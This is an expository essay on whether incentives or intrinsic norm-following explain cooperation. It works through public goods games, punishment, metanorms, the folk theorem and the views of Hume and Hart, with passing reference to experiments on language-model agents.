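# Norm-following and incentives as explanations of cooperation among agents

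## Cooperation, norms and the cost of enforcing them

Agents cooperate when they give something up so that others in their group can benefit. People do this when they pay taxes, wait their turn in a queue or join a strike. A shared rule usually covers such behavior, and anyone who breaks it can expect complaints, a fine or the loss of friends. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that expectation fully explains why people cooperate. If it does, a norm that requires sacrifice lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. Otherwise, some agents must have another reason to obey, and a full explanation must include that reason and its origin. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial agents.

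The threat of punishment is an incomplete explanation of cooperation, though it looks like the simpler one, because it doesn't explain why anyone punishes. Punishing takes time, money or nerve, and whoever does it bears that burden alone, while everyone benefits from the order it maintains.

### Two reasons for the same act

A norm is a shared rule that a group expects its members to follow, whether or not it is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts both the rule against theft and the rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms. A sanction is a penalty or reward that others attach to breaking or keeping a norm, and it can be as mild as a disapproving look. An extrinsic incentive is any consequence, such as a fine, a lost partner or a reward, that gives the agent a reason to do or avoid an act. Intrinsic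 norm-following means obeying a norm because it is the norm, whatever the agent expects to gain or lose.

Observers often cannot tell the two motives apart. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but keeps to 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket. A speed camera would record the same speed for a driver who keeps to 55 because that is the limit. The two behave differently only on a road they know has no police, where the first driver speeds up. The encyclopedia entry turns this into a general test of whether compliance stops when the external reward, punishment or social expectation is removed.

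The test is hard to apply because behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has an intrinsic motive to follow a norm. A diner who has that motive may still withhold the customary 20 per cent tip to save money, and a driver who lacks it may obey the law on an apparently empty road because he suspects a hidden patrol car. The test depends on the consequences the agent expects, which an experimenter can only partly control.

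Many people also seem to fit neither description exactly. They follow a norm only if enough others obey it or approve of obeying it. A sanction can work on them without frightening them. In *Punishing free riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) distinguish a direct effect of punishment, which makes defection unprofitable for the person facing the penalty, from an indirect effect, which reassures people that others will cooperate too. Both effects raised contributions in their experiments. So a finding that punishment increases cooperation doesn't show how much of the increase comes from fear of the penalty.

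### A public goods game

In a public goods game, each player gains by keeping their money, but all gain if everyone contributes. For example, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide simultaneously how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used this group size, endowment and rate of return with people.

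Each of the four players starts with 20 tokens. A token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, of which each player receives 0.4, so the contributor loses 0.6 on every token while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player defects and the others contribute everything, their 60 tokens grow to 96 and every player receives 24. The contributors end with 24, and the defector, who also kept the original 20, ends with 44.

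Contributing all 20 tokens therefore returns 8 to the player, a net loss of 12 whatever the others do. A player who cares only about tokens gives nothing. When all four reason this way, they reach an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no single agent would gain by acting differently. It is the only equilibrium when the game is played once, and it leaves each player 12 tokens poorer than full cooperation would.

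Peer punishment adds a second stage, in which players see who contributed what and can each decide to pay from their own earnings to reduce another player's. If each of the three contributors pays 2 tokens to take 6 from the defector, the defector loses 18 and falls from 44 to 26, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have brought. *Internal vs. External (2026)* uses this price of one token for every three removed. Its players are language-model agents, which are large language models that choose actions over several steps, often among other agents. Fehr and Gächter set a steeper schedule, in which cutting another player's earnings by a tenth cost 1 token and wiping them out cost 30.

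### The second-order free rider

The three contributors who punished now hold 22 tokens each. If one of them had left the punishing to the other two, that player would have kept 24. Such a player is a second-order free rider, someone who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing defectors to others.

| One player defects and… | Defector | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
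| nobody punishes | 44 | – | 24 |
| one contributor punishes | 38 | 22 | 24 |
| two contributors punish | 32 | 22 | 24 |
| all three punish | 26 | 22 | – |

One such player is enough to undo the deterrent. With two punishers, the defector loses 12 tokens and ends with 32, the same as contributing would have earned. Every contributor has the same reason to abstain, because contributions are already in by the time anyone can punish, so spending 2 tokens on punishment gains the punisher nothing in that round. A defector who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. Fehr and Gächter derive the same prediction for their own experiment. Purely selfish players never punish in a one-shot game, so the option to punish should not affect contributions. Their subjects did punish, and heavily. Repeated play with the same partners can change a selfish player's incentives, since punishing now may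 affect what others do later.

The players could also punish the abstainer, the contributor who did not punish the defector. If one of the two punishers spends another 2 tokens to take 6 from the abstainer, the abstainer ends up with 18, less than the 22 that punishing the defector would have left. A rule that requires this second punishment is a metanorm, a norm about enforcement. But the player who enforces the metanorm is left with 20 tokens, while the colleague who punished only the defector still has 22, so neither has an incentive in tokens to enforce it. Somebody could punish the colleague for not enforcing the metanorm, but would have to spend tokens to do so.

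Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, find none of social scientists' three earlier attempts to stop this regress convincing. Many had assumed that a state or some other outside institution does the punishing. This is reasonable for modern societies, but it moves the cost without explaining who bears it, and people cooperated before there were states. Others had assumed that punishing costs nothing, but any attempt to hurt someone carries at least a tiny cost, which is enough to deter an agent who counts only payoffs. The third proposal was that the chain of punishments continues forever. Henrich and Boyd grant that this is coherent but suspect a mathematical trick, and they doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers.

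When cooperation is already common, enforcement costs less at each step up the chain from punishing defectors to punishing those who fail to punish them, and so on. Suppose that everyone in the four-player game intends to contribute and to punish, but forgets one time in twenty. A player who punishes defectors then expects to pay about 0.3 tokens a round. Punishing non-punishers is necessary only when one player forgets to contribute and another forgets to punish, so its expected cost is about 0.03 tokens. The cost never reaches zero, so the regress is still a problem for an agent who considers only payoffs, but it might not be for an agent with even a weak motive of some other kind.

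### How the problem came to light

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest, because each enjoys the result whether or not they helped. Where people do act together, Olson looked for a "selective" incentive, which rewards or punishes individuals according to what each did, such as strikers' threats against strikebreakers.

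Critics soon asked why anybody would supply such an incentive. In 1970 Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer dismissed the importance of selective incentives, arguing that if collective action is always irrational, so is using selective incentives to bring it about. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), the sociologist Pamela Oliver agreed that using an incentive to make others cooperate provides a public good and is therefore open to free riding. But she argued that it is a separate decision with its own costs and benefits, so it can be rational where contributing is not.

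Oliver gave a condition for each decision. A person gains by cooperating when the rewards for cooperating plus the punishments for not cooperating exceed the net cost of cooperating. In the four-player game that cost is 12 tokens, so it takes three punishers to deter a defector. A person gains by using an incentive when the expected benefit from changing other people's behaviour exceeds the cost of using it. A threat that turned the lone defector into a contributor would bring each of the others 8 tokens, four times what it costs one of them to carry it out. Each contributor therefore wants the defector to believe the threat, even though none of them gains by carrying it out once it has failed.

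The same analysis shows why this literature discusses punishment more than reward. People who reward cooperation must pay every cooperator, but punishment costs them only when someone defects. In the game, reward alone would make contributing worthwhile only if each contributor received more than 12 tokens. If everyone contributed and received 13, the rewards would total 52 tokens a round, more than the 48 that full contribution creates. A threat of punishment costs little or nothing to maintain if everyone believes it. But people who are punished often resent it and may retaliate, and Oliver points out that this makes both later cooperation and later punishment more costly.

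Oliver also saw that one can add a further level of incentives. Fund-raisers who collect through workplaces give business leaders lunches and thank-you notices in newspapers, and the leaders then press their employees to contribute. Such chains are common but short, and someone at the top has to provide the first incentive. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied the question in 1986 with laboratory experiments on punishment. Price et al. (2002) cite his work, among others, for the point that providing punishment is itself a public good, and they add that second-order free riders should therefore have an evolutionary advantage over punishers.

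The name may come from Heckathorn's (1989) article *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*. Heckathorn found that cooperation in sanctioning was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the underlying task, and concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action to get started. The numbers above make this plausible, since contributing costs a player 12 tokens and punishing costs only 2. A player might well press others to contribute while keeping their own money.

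### What moves an agent, and why such agents exist

During the oil crisis of 1979, American motorists queuing for petrol got into fistfights with drivers who cut into the line. Fehr and Gächter use the episode to argue that anger can lead people to punish others even when they expect no future benefit from it. If they are right, anger explains why the motorists fought, but not why people get angry enough to punish strangers they will never meet again, even at a loss to themselves.

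People who argue about norms often conflate two questions. The first is what moves an agent to obey or to punish now. The second is what process produced agents with that motive, and why it did not remove them again. Kelly and Setman's *规范认知的心理学*, a Chinese translation of an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, treats the answers as distinct kinds of explanation that ought to support each other.

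The second-order problem is easy to solve as a puzzle about present motives but hard as a puzzle about origins. Oliver suggests treating a norm of solidarity as something that lowers the felt cost of cooperating. A player who values keeping the norm at more than 12 tokens will then contribute without any threat of sanction, and one who values punishing a cheat at more than 2 tokens will punish. But a player who punishes still ends the round with 22 tokens, while one who abstains has 24. If people copy whoever earns most, or if the better-off leave more descendants, the taste for punishing should die out, even if punishers enjoy it.

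A purely incentive-based account need not posit such a taste, but some doubt that it can then explain norms adequately. *Norms as Equilibria* (Lahno, 2016) surveys accounts that treat a norm as a device for settling on one of several possible equilibria, and concludes that pure rational-choice theory cannot fully explain the power of norms to motivate.

There are three competing explanations of why agents keep norms that require sacrifice. If incentives suffice, agents obey norms and punish violators because they benefit from doing so once all the consequences are counted, including those in later rounds. If norm-following is a motive of its own, agents obey and enforce at least some norms for the norms' own sake, and would do so with nothing to gain, as long as the sacrifice was not too great. If incentives produce lasting motives, sanctions and other pressures first made obedience beneficial,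 and learning or evolution then turned it into a motive that works without them, a process known as internalisation. Evidence that people obey when nobody can punish them would count against the first explanation, but it would not decide between the other two, which may differ only over how the motive arose, not over what motivates an agent now.

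## The view that incentives alone explain norm-following

In a single round of the four-player game, punishing a defector costs 2 tokens and earns the punisher nothing. People who think incentives suffice accept this, but argue that people seldom meet for only one round, and that an agent who expects to meet the same people again will pay 2 tokens now if refusing would cost more than 2 later. On this view, a norm can last even if nobody cares about it or enjoys punishing.

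### How repetition ends the regress

Suppose the four players expect to keep playing, and each values a token in the next round at a fraction δ of a token now. This fraction, the discount factor, reflects both impatience and the chance that the group breaks up before the next round.

All four follow the same rule. They contribute everything and punish anyone who doesn't, but if anyone fails to punish, they all permanently stop contributing and punishing.

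Now one player defects. A contributor who joins the punishment pays 2 tokens, and the group goes back to earning 32 each per round. A contributor who abstains saves the 2 tokens, but from the next round on everyone earns only 20. Abstaining therefore costs 12 tokens in every later round, and that stream of losses is worth 12δ + 12δ² + 12δ³ + … = 12δ/(1 − δ) today. Punishing pays if

12δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/7.

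A player would refuse to punish only if they valued a token in the next round at less than about 14 per cent of a token now.

The other steps also hold for selfish players. Expecting three others to punish is enough to deter a player from defecting. The threat to stop contributing is credible because once the others have stopped, anyone who continued would lose 12 tokens a round. This threat also ends the regress, because failing to punish breaks the rule too, and the penalty is that everyone stops contributing, which each player prefers to do once the others have stopped.

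The general result is the folk theorem, which holds that sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than a certain minimum. That minimum is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player, however well that player responds. In the four-player game, the other three can contribute nothing and each pay 2 tokens to take 6 from their target, who is left with at most 2. The theorem therefore covers many outcomes, including some in which everyone gets less than the 20 tokens they would have if they ignored one another.

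Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future and who carry out a threat only if doing so is in their interest when the time comes. Punishers, they write, "must themselves be threatened with punishment if they fail to punish". Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had already met this requirement for players who don't discount the future, using a series of punishments in which players carry out each one for fear of the next.

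Fudenberg and Maskin show that the chain of punishments can fail once players discount future payoffs. In their example, punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, so making a player carry out a punishment requires the threat of a longer one, and enforcing that threat requires one longer still. An impatient player gives little weight to the distant end of a long punishment, so each further level requires a discount factor δ closer to 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough for every level. Henrich and Boyd's suspicion of the infinite chain was therefore reasonable, at least for chains built this way.

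But the theorem doesn't need an endless series of punishments for failing to punish. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for three or more players, the group keeps a deviator's payoff low just long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, then moves to an arrangement that gives each punisher a small bonus. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and loses the bonus. The same rule applies to whoever deviated last, however many deviations came before.

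This construction works only if the group can reward punishers without also rewarding the deviator. The theorem fails in Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player game, where all players always receive equal payoffs. The four-player game avoids this problem because players can take tokens from one person at a time.

A more common difficulty arises when players know which round is last. Nobody has a reason to punish in that round, so everyone defects in it. Players in the round before then have nothing to lose later, so they have no reason to punish either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by supposing that each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning committed to some rule of conduct regardless of payoff. If the game is long enough, sane players then behave as the crazy ones would until near the end, because they benefit from keeping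 the others unsure which type they are. This solution leaves nearly everyone selfish, but it requires selfish players to believe that a few people follow a rule regardless of payoff, which is roughly what proponents of the rival view believe about people in general.

### Useless norms are almost as easy to enforce

Suppose the group also expects its members to attend a ceremony each round. It does no good to anyone, and each player would pay 5 tokens to skip it. Everyone now gets the equivalent of 27 tokens a round instead of 32. If cooperation collapses, so does the ceremony, and everyone gets 20. A missed punishment therefore costs 7 tokens in every later round instead of 12, and punishing pays if

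7δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 2/9.

The threshold has risen only from about 0.14 to 0.22, so most players patient enough to enforce contributions will also enforce the ceremony. A player who skips the ceremony saves 5 tokens but loses 18 to the penalty. Skipping the contribution as well would save 17 tokens in total, which is still less than the 18 lost. All four players would be better off without the ceremony, but any player who drops it alone ends up worse off.

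In this version, people keep up the ceremony because they fear losing the gains from cooperation. If the ceremony cost 12 tokens, it would use up those gains, and nobody would fear a collapse. A group that punishes its non-punishers directly doesn't have this limit, because the penalties make people comply even when there is no useful cooperation to lose.

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) reached this conclusion with an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Some agents in the model cooperate and punish defectors, some cooperate only after someone has punished them, and some cooperate but never punish. These types can coexist if a single agent gains more from the group's cooperation than it loses by coercing everyone else. Punishers stay in the minority, though, because cooperators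 who never punish get the same benefits without the losses from punishing.

Boyd and Richerson also considered moralists, who cooperate, punish defectors, and punish anyone who fails to punish. Once moralists are common and the penalties are large enough, no other strategy can spread. But the same reasoning applies to any burdensome behaviour, whether or not it helps the group, because an agent in a population of moralists weighs the burden of obeying only against the punishment for disobeying.

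There is some experimental evidence that punishment can sustain harmful norms as well as cooperation. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports experiments in which people played a public goods game where contributing lost money for the group as well as for the contributor. They contributed more when they could punish one another, and so ended up with less money. In a follow-up, most people who judged the behaviour thought it inappropriate not to contribute, even though keeping the money was better for everyone.

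Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, re-ran the strategies with eight language-model agents who shared restaurant bills. Ordering the expensive dish counted as defection, and the other agents could scold the defector by giving up some of their own payoff. After each meal, an agent might copy the strategy of someone who had done better. Punishment helped cooperative norms to emerge, much as Boyd and Richerson's model predicts. However, each agent's prompt told it which strategy to follow, so the moralists punished because they were instructed to. The experiment therefore provides evidence about which strategies spread, but little about whether a self-interested agent would choose to punish.

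The ceremony both helps and hurts the incentive view. People enforce many real norms that are useless or harmful, which is hard to explain if norms exist because they serve the group. Incentives can explain this, but because they fit useful and useless norms equally well, they can't explain why a group has the norms it has.

### Axelrod's metanorms game

The players in the folk theorem work out what will happen if they shirk. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer model to ask whether enforcement could also survive among agents who don't reason about consequences but inherit the habits of those who did well. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the model and tested how far its results held in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

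Twenty agents get regular opportunities to defect. A defector gains 3 points and costs each of the others 1. Each opportunity comes with a known chance, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. An agent has two traits:

- *Boldness* sets how much risk of being seen it accepts. It defects when its boldness is higher than the chance of being seen.
- *Vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen, which costs it 2 points and the defector 9.

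After four rounds, agents with unusually high scores leave two copies of themselves, agents with unusually low scores leave none, and a few traits mutate at random. Under these rules the norm eventually collapses. Punishing lowers an agent's score, so vengeful agents leave fewer copies than agents who don't punish defections, and as vengefulness falls, boldness rises.

Axelrod then added a metanorm: agents who see a defection and ignore it can be punished by anyone who sees them ignore it. The chance of being seen and the payoffs lost by punisher and punished are the same as for the original defection. One trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and the norm became established every time.

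Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which he could not have done with the computers of 1986. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The rarity of defection undermines the norm. In this model, an agent's success depends on how it does relative to the others. A defector gains 3 points and sets each rival back 1, a relative gain of 4. If all nineteen others punish every defection they see, a defector whom everyone sees loses 171 points while each rival loses 2, a relative loss of 169. Defecting therefore improves an agent's relative position only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. Hardly any agents see the few defections that still happen, so hardly any can see who leaves them unpunished.

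By a rough calculation from the same payoffs, an agent who ignores a defection risks a 9-point penalty from each of eighteen others, an expected loss of 162 points times the chance of being seen. Punishing loses the agent 2 points, so it improves the agent's own score only if that chance is above 1 in 81. When boldness drifts below this level, forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones, so vengefulness declines and boldness can then rise without much risk.

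Several of Galan and Izquierdo's other results depend on the same mechanism. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent violations gave agents more occasions to punish those who let violations pass. When they cut the stakes of metanorm punishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They think the lower stakes are more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at a colleague who didn't complain about the lateness. The norm also collapsed sooner, and the collapse was close to permanent, when agents reproduced by meeting in random pairs and the higher scorer left a copy.

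Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last if agents could punish defectors without also punishing non-punishers, but *The evolution of metanorms*, a later replication that broadly supports Axelrod, reports that the two kinds of punishment don't need to be linked. Either way, the simulation is weaker evidence for the incentive view than its reputation suggests. Metanorms can delay a collapse, but whether they prevent one depends on details that Axelrod had little reason to think important. Players in the folk theorem can foresee the consequences of shirking, so they still punish after a long quiet period. In the simulation, punishing is a habit, and it can disappear unnoticed if nobody has needed it for many generations.

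### Enforcement among strangers

In the worked example, the same four people meet every round and see everything the others do. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori 1992) studies the case where people keep changing partners, as buyers and sellers in a large market do. A victim may never meet the cheater again, so any sanction has to come from others.

Kandori gave an example in which cooperation survives even though each person knows only what has happened to them. Everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and from then on they cheat everybody they meet. Their victims do the same, so one act of cheating spreads through the community and eventually reaches the person who started it. A patient player who foresees this doesn't cheat. Victims don't need public spirit to play their part, because they have less to gain from being honest once they know that cheating is spreading.

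The threat is crude because a single mistake can ruin cooperation for everybody. In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison described a version that requires less patience and lets the community recover. Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each person carries a label, such as a credit rating, that others update in a regular way after every meeting.

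Later theorists have extended the result to other kinds of exchange. In *Enforcing social norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) showed that anonymous traders who see only their own transactions can sustain honest dealing in a wide range of games. In their solution, one side of the market first spends a period building trust by passing up chances to cheat.

These proofs show that cooperation is possible, but people may not behave as the proofs require. When John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested Kandori's example in the laboratory in 2008, random matching prevented a cooperative norm from developing, even when participants had some information about their partners' past choices. A selfish player has reason to avoid starting an epidemic of cheating only if everyone else would spread it, and people who have just met have little reason to expect that.

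### Punishing by refusing to help

Fining someone uses up some of the punisher's resources, while refusing to do them a favour saves the resources the favour would have taken. Panchanathan and Boyd based an explanation of enforcement on this difference in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004).

In one model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project. Then, over a longer period, they can give up some of their own payoff to help one another. People help those in good standing. They lose their own good standing if they didn't contribute or if they refuse to help someone who has it, but not if they refuse to help a free rider.

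The four-player game can include a stage after contributions in which each player may help any other player by paying 2 tokens to give them 6. If everyone helps everyone, each player spends 6 tokens and receives 18, a gain of 12. A defector whom nobody helps misses this gain. One such stage therefore cancels the 12 tokens gained by defecting, and two make contributing the better choice. Refusing to help the defector saves each player 2 tokens per stage, so no one gains by leaving the enforcement to others.

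*Human cooperation* (2005), a reply published in *Nature*, questions whether the argument has solved the second-order problem. It objects that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project and accept help but never give any. Panchanathan and Boyd answered the criticism. The natural defence is that, under the standing rule, people who never help should soon lose their good standing and stop receiving help. That defence assumes that everyone keeps track of who refused whom, and why. An onlooker who sees only that Ann refused to help Bob can't tell whether she was punishing a free rider or being mean to a neighbour.

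Panchanathan and Boyd also found that their strategy can't spread when only a few people use it. If most people help one another without regard to who contributed to the common project, the few who start considering contributions gain nothing by doing so. The model therefore explains how an established arrangement can last, but not how it began.

### Agreeing on what to punish

All three contributors are needed to deter a defector in the four-player game, so deterrence fails if one of them thinks the defector had a good excuse, even though all three are willing to punish a real breach. Enforcement is therefore partly a coordination problem, and Hadfield and Weingast (2012) make this the centre of their theory in *What is Law?*

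Hadfield and Weingast assume self-interested agents and no police. A cheat suffers only if enough people independently refuse to deal with them, as medieval merchants and the miners of Gold Rush California sometimes did. People disagree about what counts as cheating, so a boycott needs a common source, such as a court, a council of elders or custom, that labels acts as wrongful or not. Hadfield and Weingast show that, given such a source, collective punishment alone can deter wrongdoing in equilibrium.

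Hadfield and Weingast found that law can coordinate enforcement only to the extent that it classifies acts unambiguously. From this they derive several features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law, including clarity, stability and generality. In their model, a legal system has these features because people wouldn't otherwise help punish violations, though philosophers usually praise them as fair.

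The theory must still explain why each person would join a boycott when they lose something by it. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that punishing signals continued support for the order and that people punish to keep it from collapsing, the same motive as in the repeated four-player game. A later statement of the theory, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the motive for third-party punishment as an open question. According to that work, people may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, but the theory doesn't depend on one. Since the model assumes only that agents pursue their own ends, the same work applies it to AI agents that can tell which acts a group punishes.

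The economist Kaushik Basu argues that a law has force only because officials are willing to apply it. Police can decline to arrest, judges can decline to convict, and a president can ignore a court order. Each acts on what they expect the others to do, so in Basu's words, "the state is nothing but a set of beliefs". Paying an official to collect fines in the four-player game would therefore not end the regress by itself. The official needs a reason to collect the fines and refuse bribes, and that reason has to come from other people who will act if the official doesn't.

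Hadfield and Weingast use this to make what is probably the best general argument for the incentive view. Like Henrich and Boyd, they object to explanations that take an effective government for granted. But they write that scholars who explain order by a taste for fairness or obedience also assume away "the problem of explaining how such preferences emerge". An account that starts from ordinary self-interest needs fewer assumptions. This is a good reason to try incentives first, but it isn't evidence that people lack the other motives, and someone who can show where those motives come from has answered the objection.

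### Mistakes

A rule that ends cooperation for good after one missed punishment is dangerous among people who forget things. Suppose again that each of the four players forgets one in twenty contributions, and also one in twenty punishments. Somebody will miss a punishment in about 3 per cent of rounds, so cooperation will last about 35 rounds on average. All four then lose 12 tokens a round for ever because of one person's lapse, so they would be better off overlooking it. If they expect to overlook it, the threat of ending cooperation no longer deters them from skipping punishments.

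Defenders of the view reply that the penalty can be much milder. The group could stop contributing for one round after a missed punishment and then resume. Someone who doesn't punish saves 2 tokens but loses 12 in the next round, so punishing is worthwhile if 12δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/6. This is only slightly stricter than the 1/7 required with permanent collapse, and the group loses about one round in 35 instead of all future rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin's punishments are also temporary if the player stops deviating.

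The reply works well if everyone agrees on what happened, but less well if players make different mistakes about who did what, since some will then suspend cooperation while others continue. In *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, Fudenberg and co-authors point out that the classic models, including Kandori's, leave out noise and so can't show how well a community would do when errors are common. In their model, community enforcement suits low-stakes relationships, such as passing on advice or recommending someone for a job. When the stakes are higher, people may do better to deal repeatedly with a fixed partner or a small group.

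### Violations that nobody sees

A defector in the four-player game gains 12 tokens but loses 18 if the others find out. A player therefore gains on average by defecting whenever the chance of discovery is below two thirds. A chance of discovery that high is hard to achieve for tax returns or for anything people do at home.

One reply is to raise the penalty. If the penalty were 36 tokens, a one-in-three chance of discovery would be enough to deter the offence. But heavier penalties do more harm when they fall on innocent people, and someone has to be willing to impose them. Another reply is that people are rarely certain an offence will stay secret, because gossip in a small community spreads news of it well beyond the witnesses.

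Failures to punish are often harder to see than the original offence, since an onlooker may not know whether the person who did nothing had noticed it. Incentives can still explain punishment in this case, because abstaining saves only 2 tokens and a one-round suspension costs 12, so a one-in-six chance of discovery is enough to deter a patient player. Galan and Izquierdo's simulations show that the expected loss no longer outweighs the saving when both the offence and the failure to punish are hard to see.

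None of these replies covers an agent who is sure that nobody will ever find out about a violation. The view predicts that such an agent will break the norm if there is anything to gain, and its defenders can accept this.

### Large groups

Repetition is much less effective at sustaining cooperation in larger groups. Henrich and Boyd report that in evolutionary models of the repeated game, reciprocity is unlikely to support cooperation among unrelated individuals in groups larger than about ten. If the only sanction is to stop cooperating, it harms everyone in the group, including those who did nothing wrong. A large group also nearly always contains somebody who has just made a mistake. With a hundred players who each forget one time in twenty, about five would fail to contribute in a typical round. Nearly a hundred others are supposed to punish each of them, and someone would almost certainly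 forget to. A rule that suspended cooperation after every such lapse would therefore suspend it permanently.

Boyd and Richerson's moralists avoid part of this problem because they aim their punishment at the offender. Labels like those Kandori described also help, since nobody has to remember a hundred histories. In a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and act only if enough others signal too. In the four-player game, a contributor who waits for two partners never wastes tokens on a punishment too weak to deter anyone. Each person also gives up less to punish as more join in, so punishers can recover what they give up once the group is large enough.

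According to these replies, selfish agents can cooperate in large groups, but only if they know who offended, who is willing to punish and who shirked. Someone has to collect and check that information, which is another public good that others can free ride on.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem allows both the ceremony and full cooperation as equilibria, and universal defection remains one too. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that repetition and punishment give artificial agents more ways to cooperate but don't remove any of the bad outcomes. Agents may also prefer different equilibria, and selfish agents may even punish cooperators.

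The usual reply is that something outside the game determines which equilibrium the group reaches. It may be history, an obvious precedent, or an institution like those Hadfield and Weingast describe, which announces what the group will punish. Once everyone expects a particular rule, self-interest is enough to keep it in place. This is plausible, but it moves much of the explanation away from incentives. Two groups with identical payoffs may keep opposite norms because their members have come to expect different things.

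Willis and colleagues propose that, before playing, agents sign a contract to share their winnings, which changes the game so that only the good outcome is left. In the four-player game, a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, and each of the others gains 0.4. If each player keeps 40 per cent of their earnings and gives 20 per cent to each of the other three, the contributor loses 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 tokens and gets back 3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24 from the others. A player who keeps less than 40 per cent gains by contributing, whatever the others do, and nobody has to punish anyone. But the contract still needs enforcing, and Willis and colleagues leave open how agents should do that.

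Although the theory permits almost any norm, it predicts how behaviour should change with circumstances. If the price of punishing rose from 2 tokens to 6, players would need a discount factor of at least 1/3 instead of 1/7, so less patient groups should stop enforcing their norms. Cooperation should weaken as a known final round approaches. A player who is certain that this is the last round and that nobody will learn what they did should keep all 20 tokens.

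## The view that agents follow norms for their own sake

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes the sort of person who would always keep all 20 tokens in a secret last round, and calls him a "sensible knave". The knave agrees that honesty is a good general rule and that society could not survive without respect for property. But he sees that a well-chosen theft can make him richer without much harm to society, so he keeps the rule and "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

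If incentives are enough to explain cooperation, everyone is a knave of this kind. Yet most people don't seem to look for exceptions so carefully. Defenders of the incentive view can reply that people may overestimate the chance of being found out, or may find that working out the odds each time is more trouble than it is worth. Hume partly agrees, observing that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation eventually meet a temptation they can't resist and then lose everyone's trust for good.

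Hume's main answer is that honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to outweigh the feeling. He admits that this won't move a knave who lacks the feeling, and that it is hard to find an argument that would. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether he has a fully satisfactory answer. His answer is weak as advice to knaves, but it can explain why most people aren't knaves without persuading those who are.

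Hume also mentions peace of mind, but a bad conscience hurts only people who already object to cheating. He makes the general point that self-love needs "an original propensity of some kind" to work on. Someone who stays honest to avoid a bad conscience is arguably looking after their own comfort, which is a different motive from thinking they owe honesty. If a harmless pill removed guilt for a day, a player who contributes only to avoid guilt would take it and keep the 20 tokens, but a player who thinks they owe the contribution would have no use for it.

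### Being obliged and having an obligation

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against the theory that a legal duty is just a likelihood of punishment. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a gunman who demands someone's money. The victim is obliged to hand it over, but nobody would say that the victim has an obligation to. A man who has bribed the police and the court still has an obligation to report for military service, even though he runs no risk of punishment. If "obligation" meant a risk of punishment, it would be a contradiction to say that he has an obligation but runs no risk, and it plainly isn't.

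Hart says that people who accept a rule take what he calls the internal point of view towards it. Somebody who has watched a junction for long enough can predict that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. Drivers can predict this too, but they also treat the red light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. People who accept a rule think that breaking it justifies hostility as well as making it likely.

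On the incentive view, enforcement requires a payoff for everyone who punishes, whereas people who accept a rule in Hart's sense already have a reason to object when somebody breaks it. Hart argues that in a small society without officials, where people are about equally strong, those who obey only from fear must be a minority, because otherwise there would be too little pressure for them to fear. The folk theorem shows that this isn't strictly true, since patient, self-interested agents who all expect the same punishments can keep one another obedient through fear alone. Hart's claim is more plausible for people who forget things and misjudge one another.

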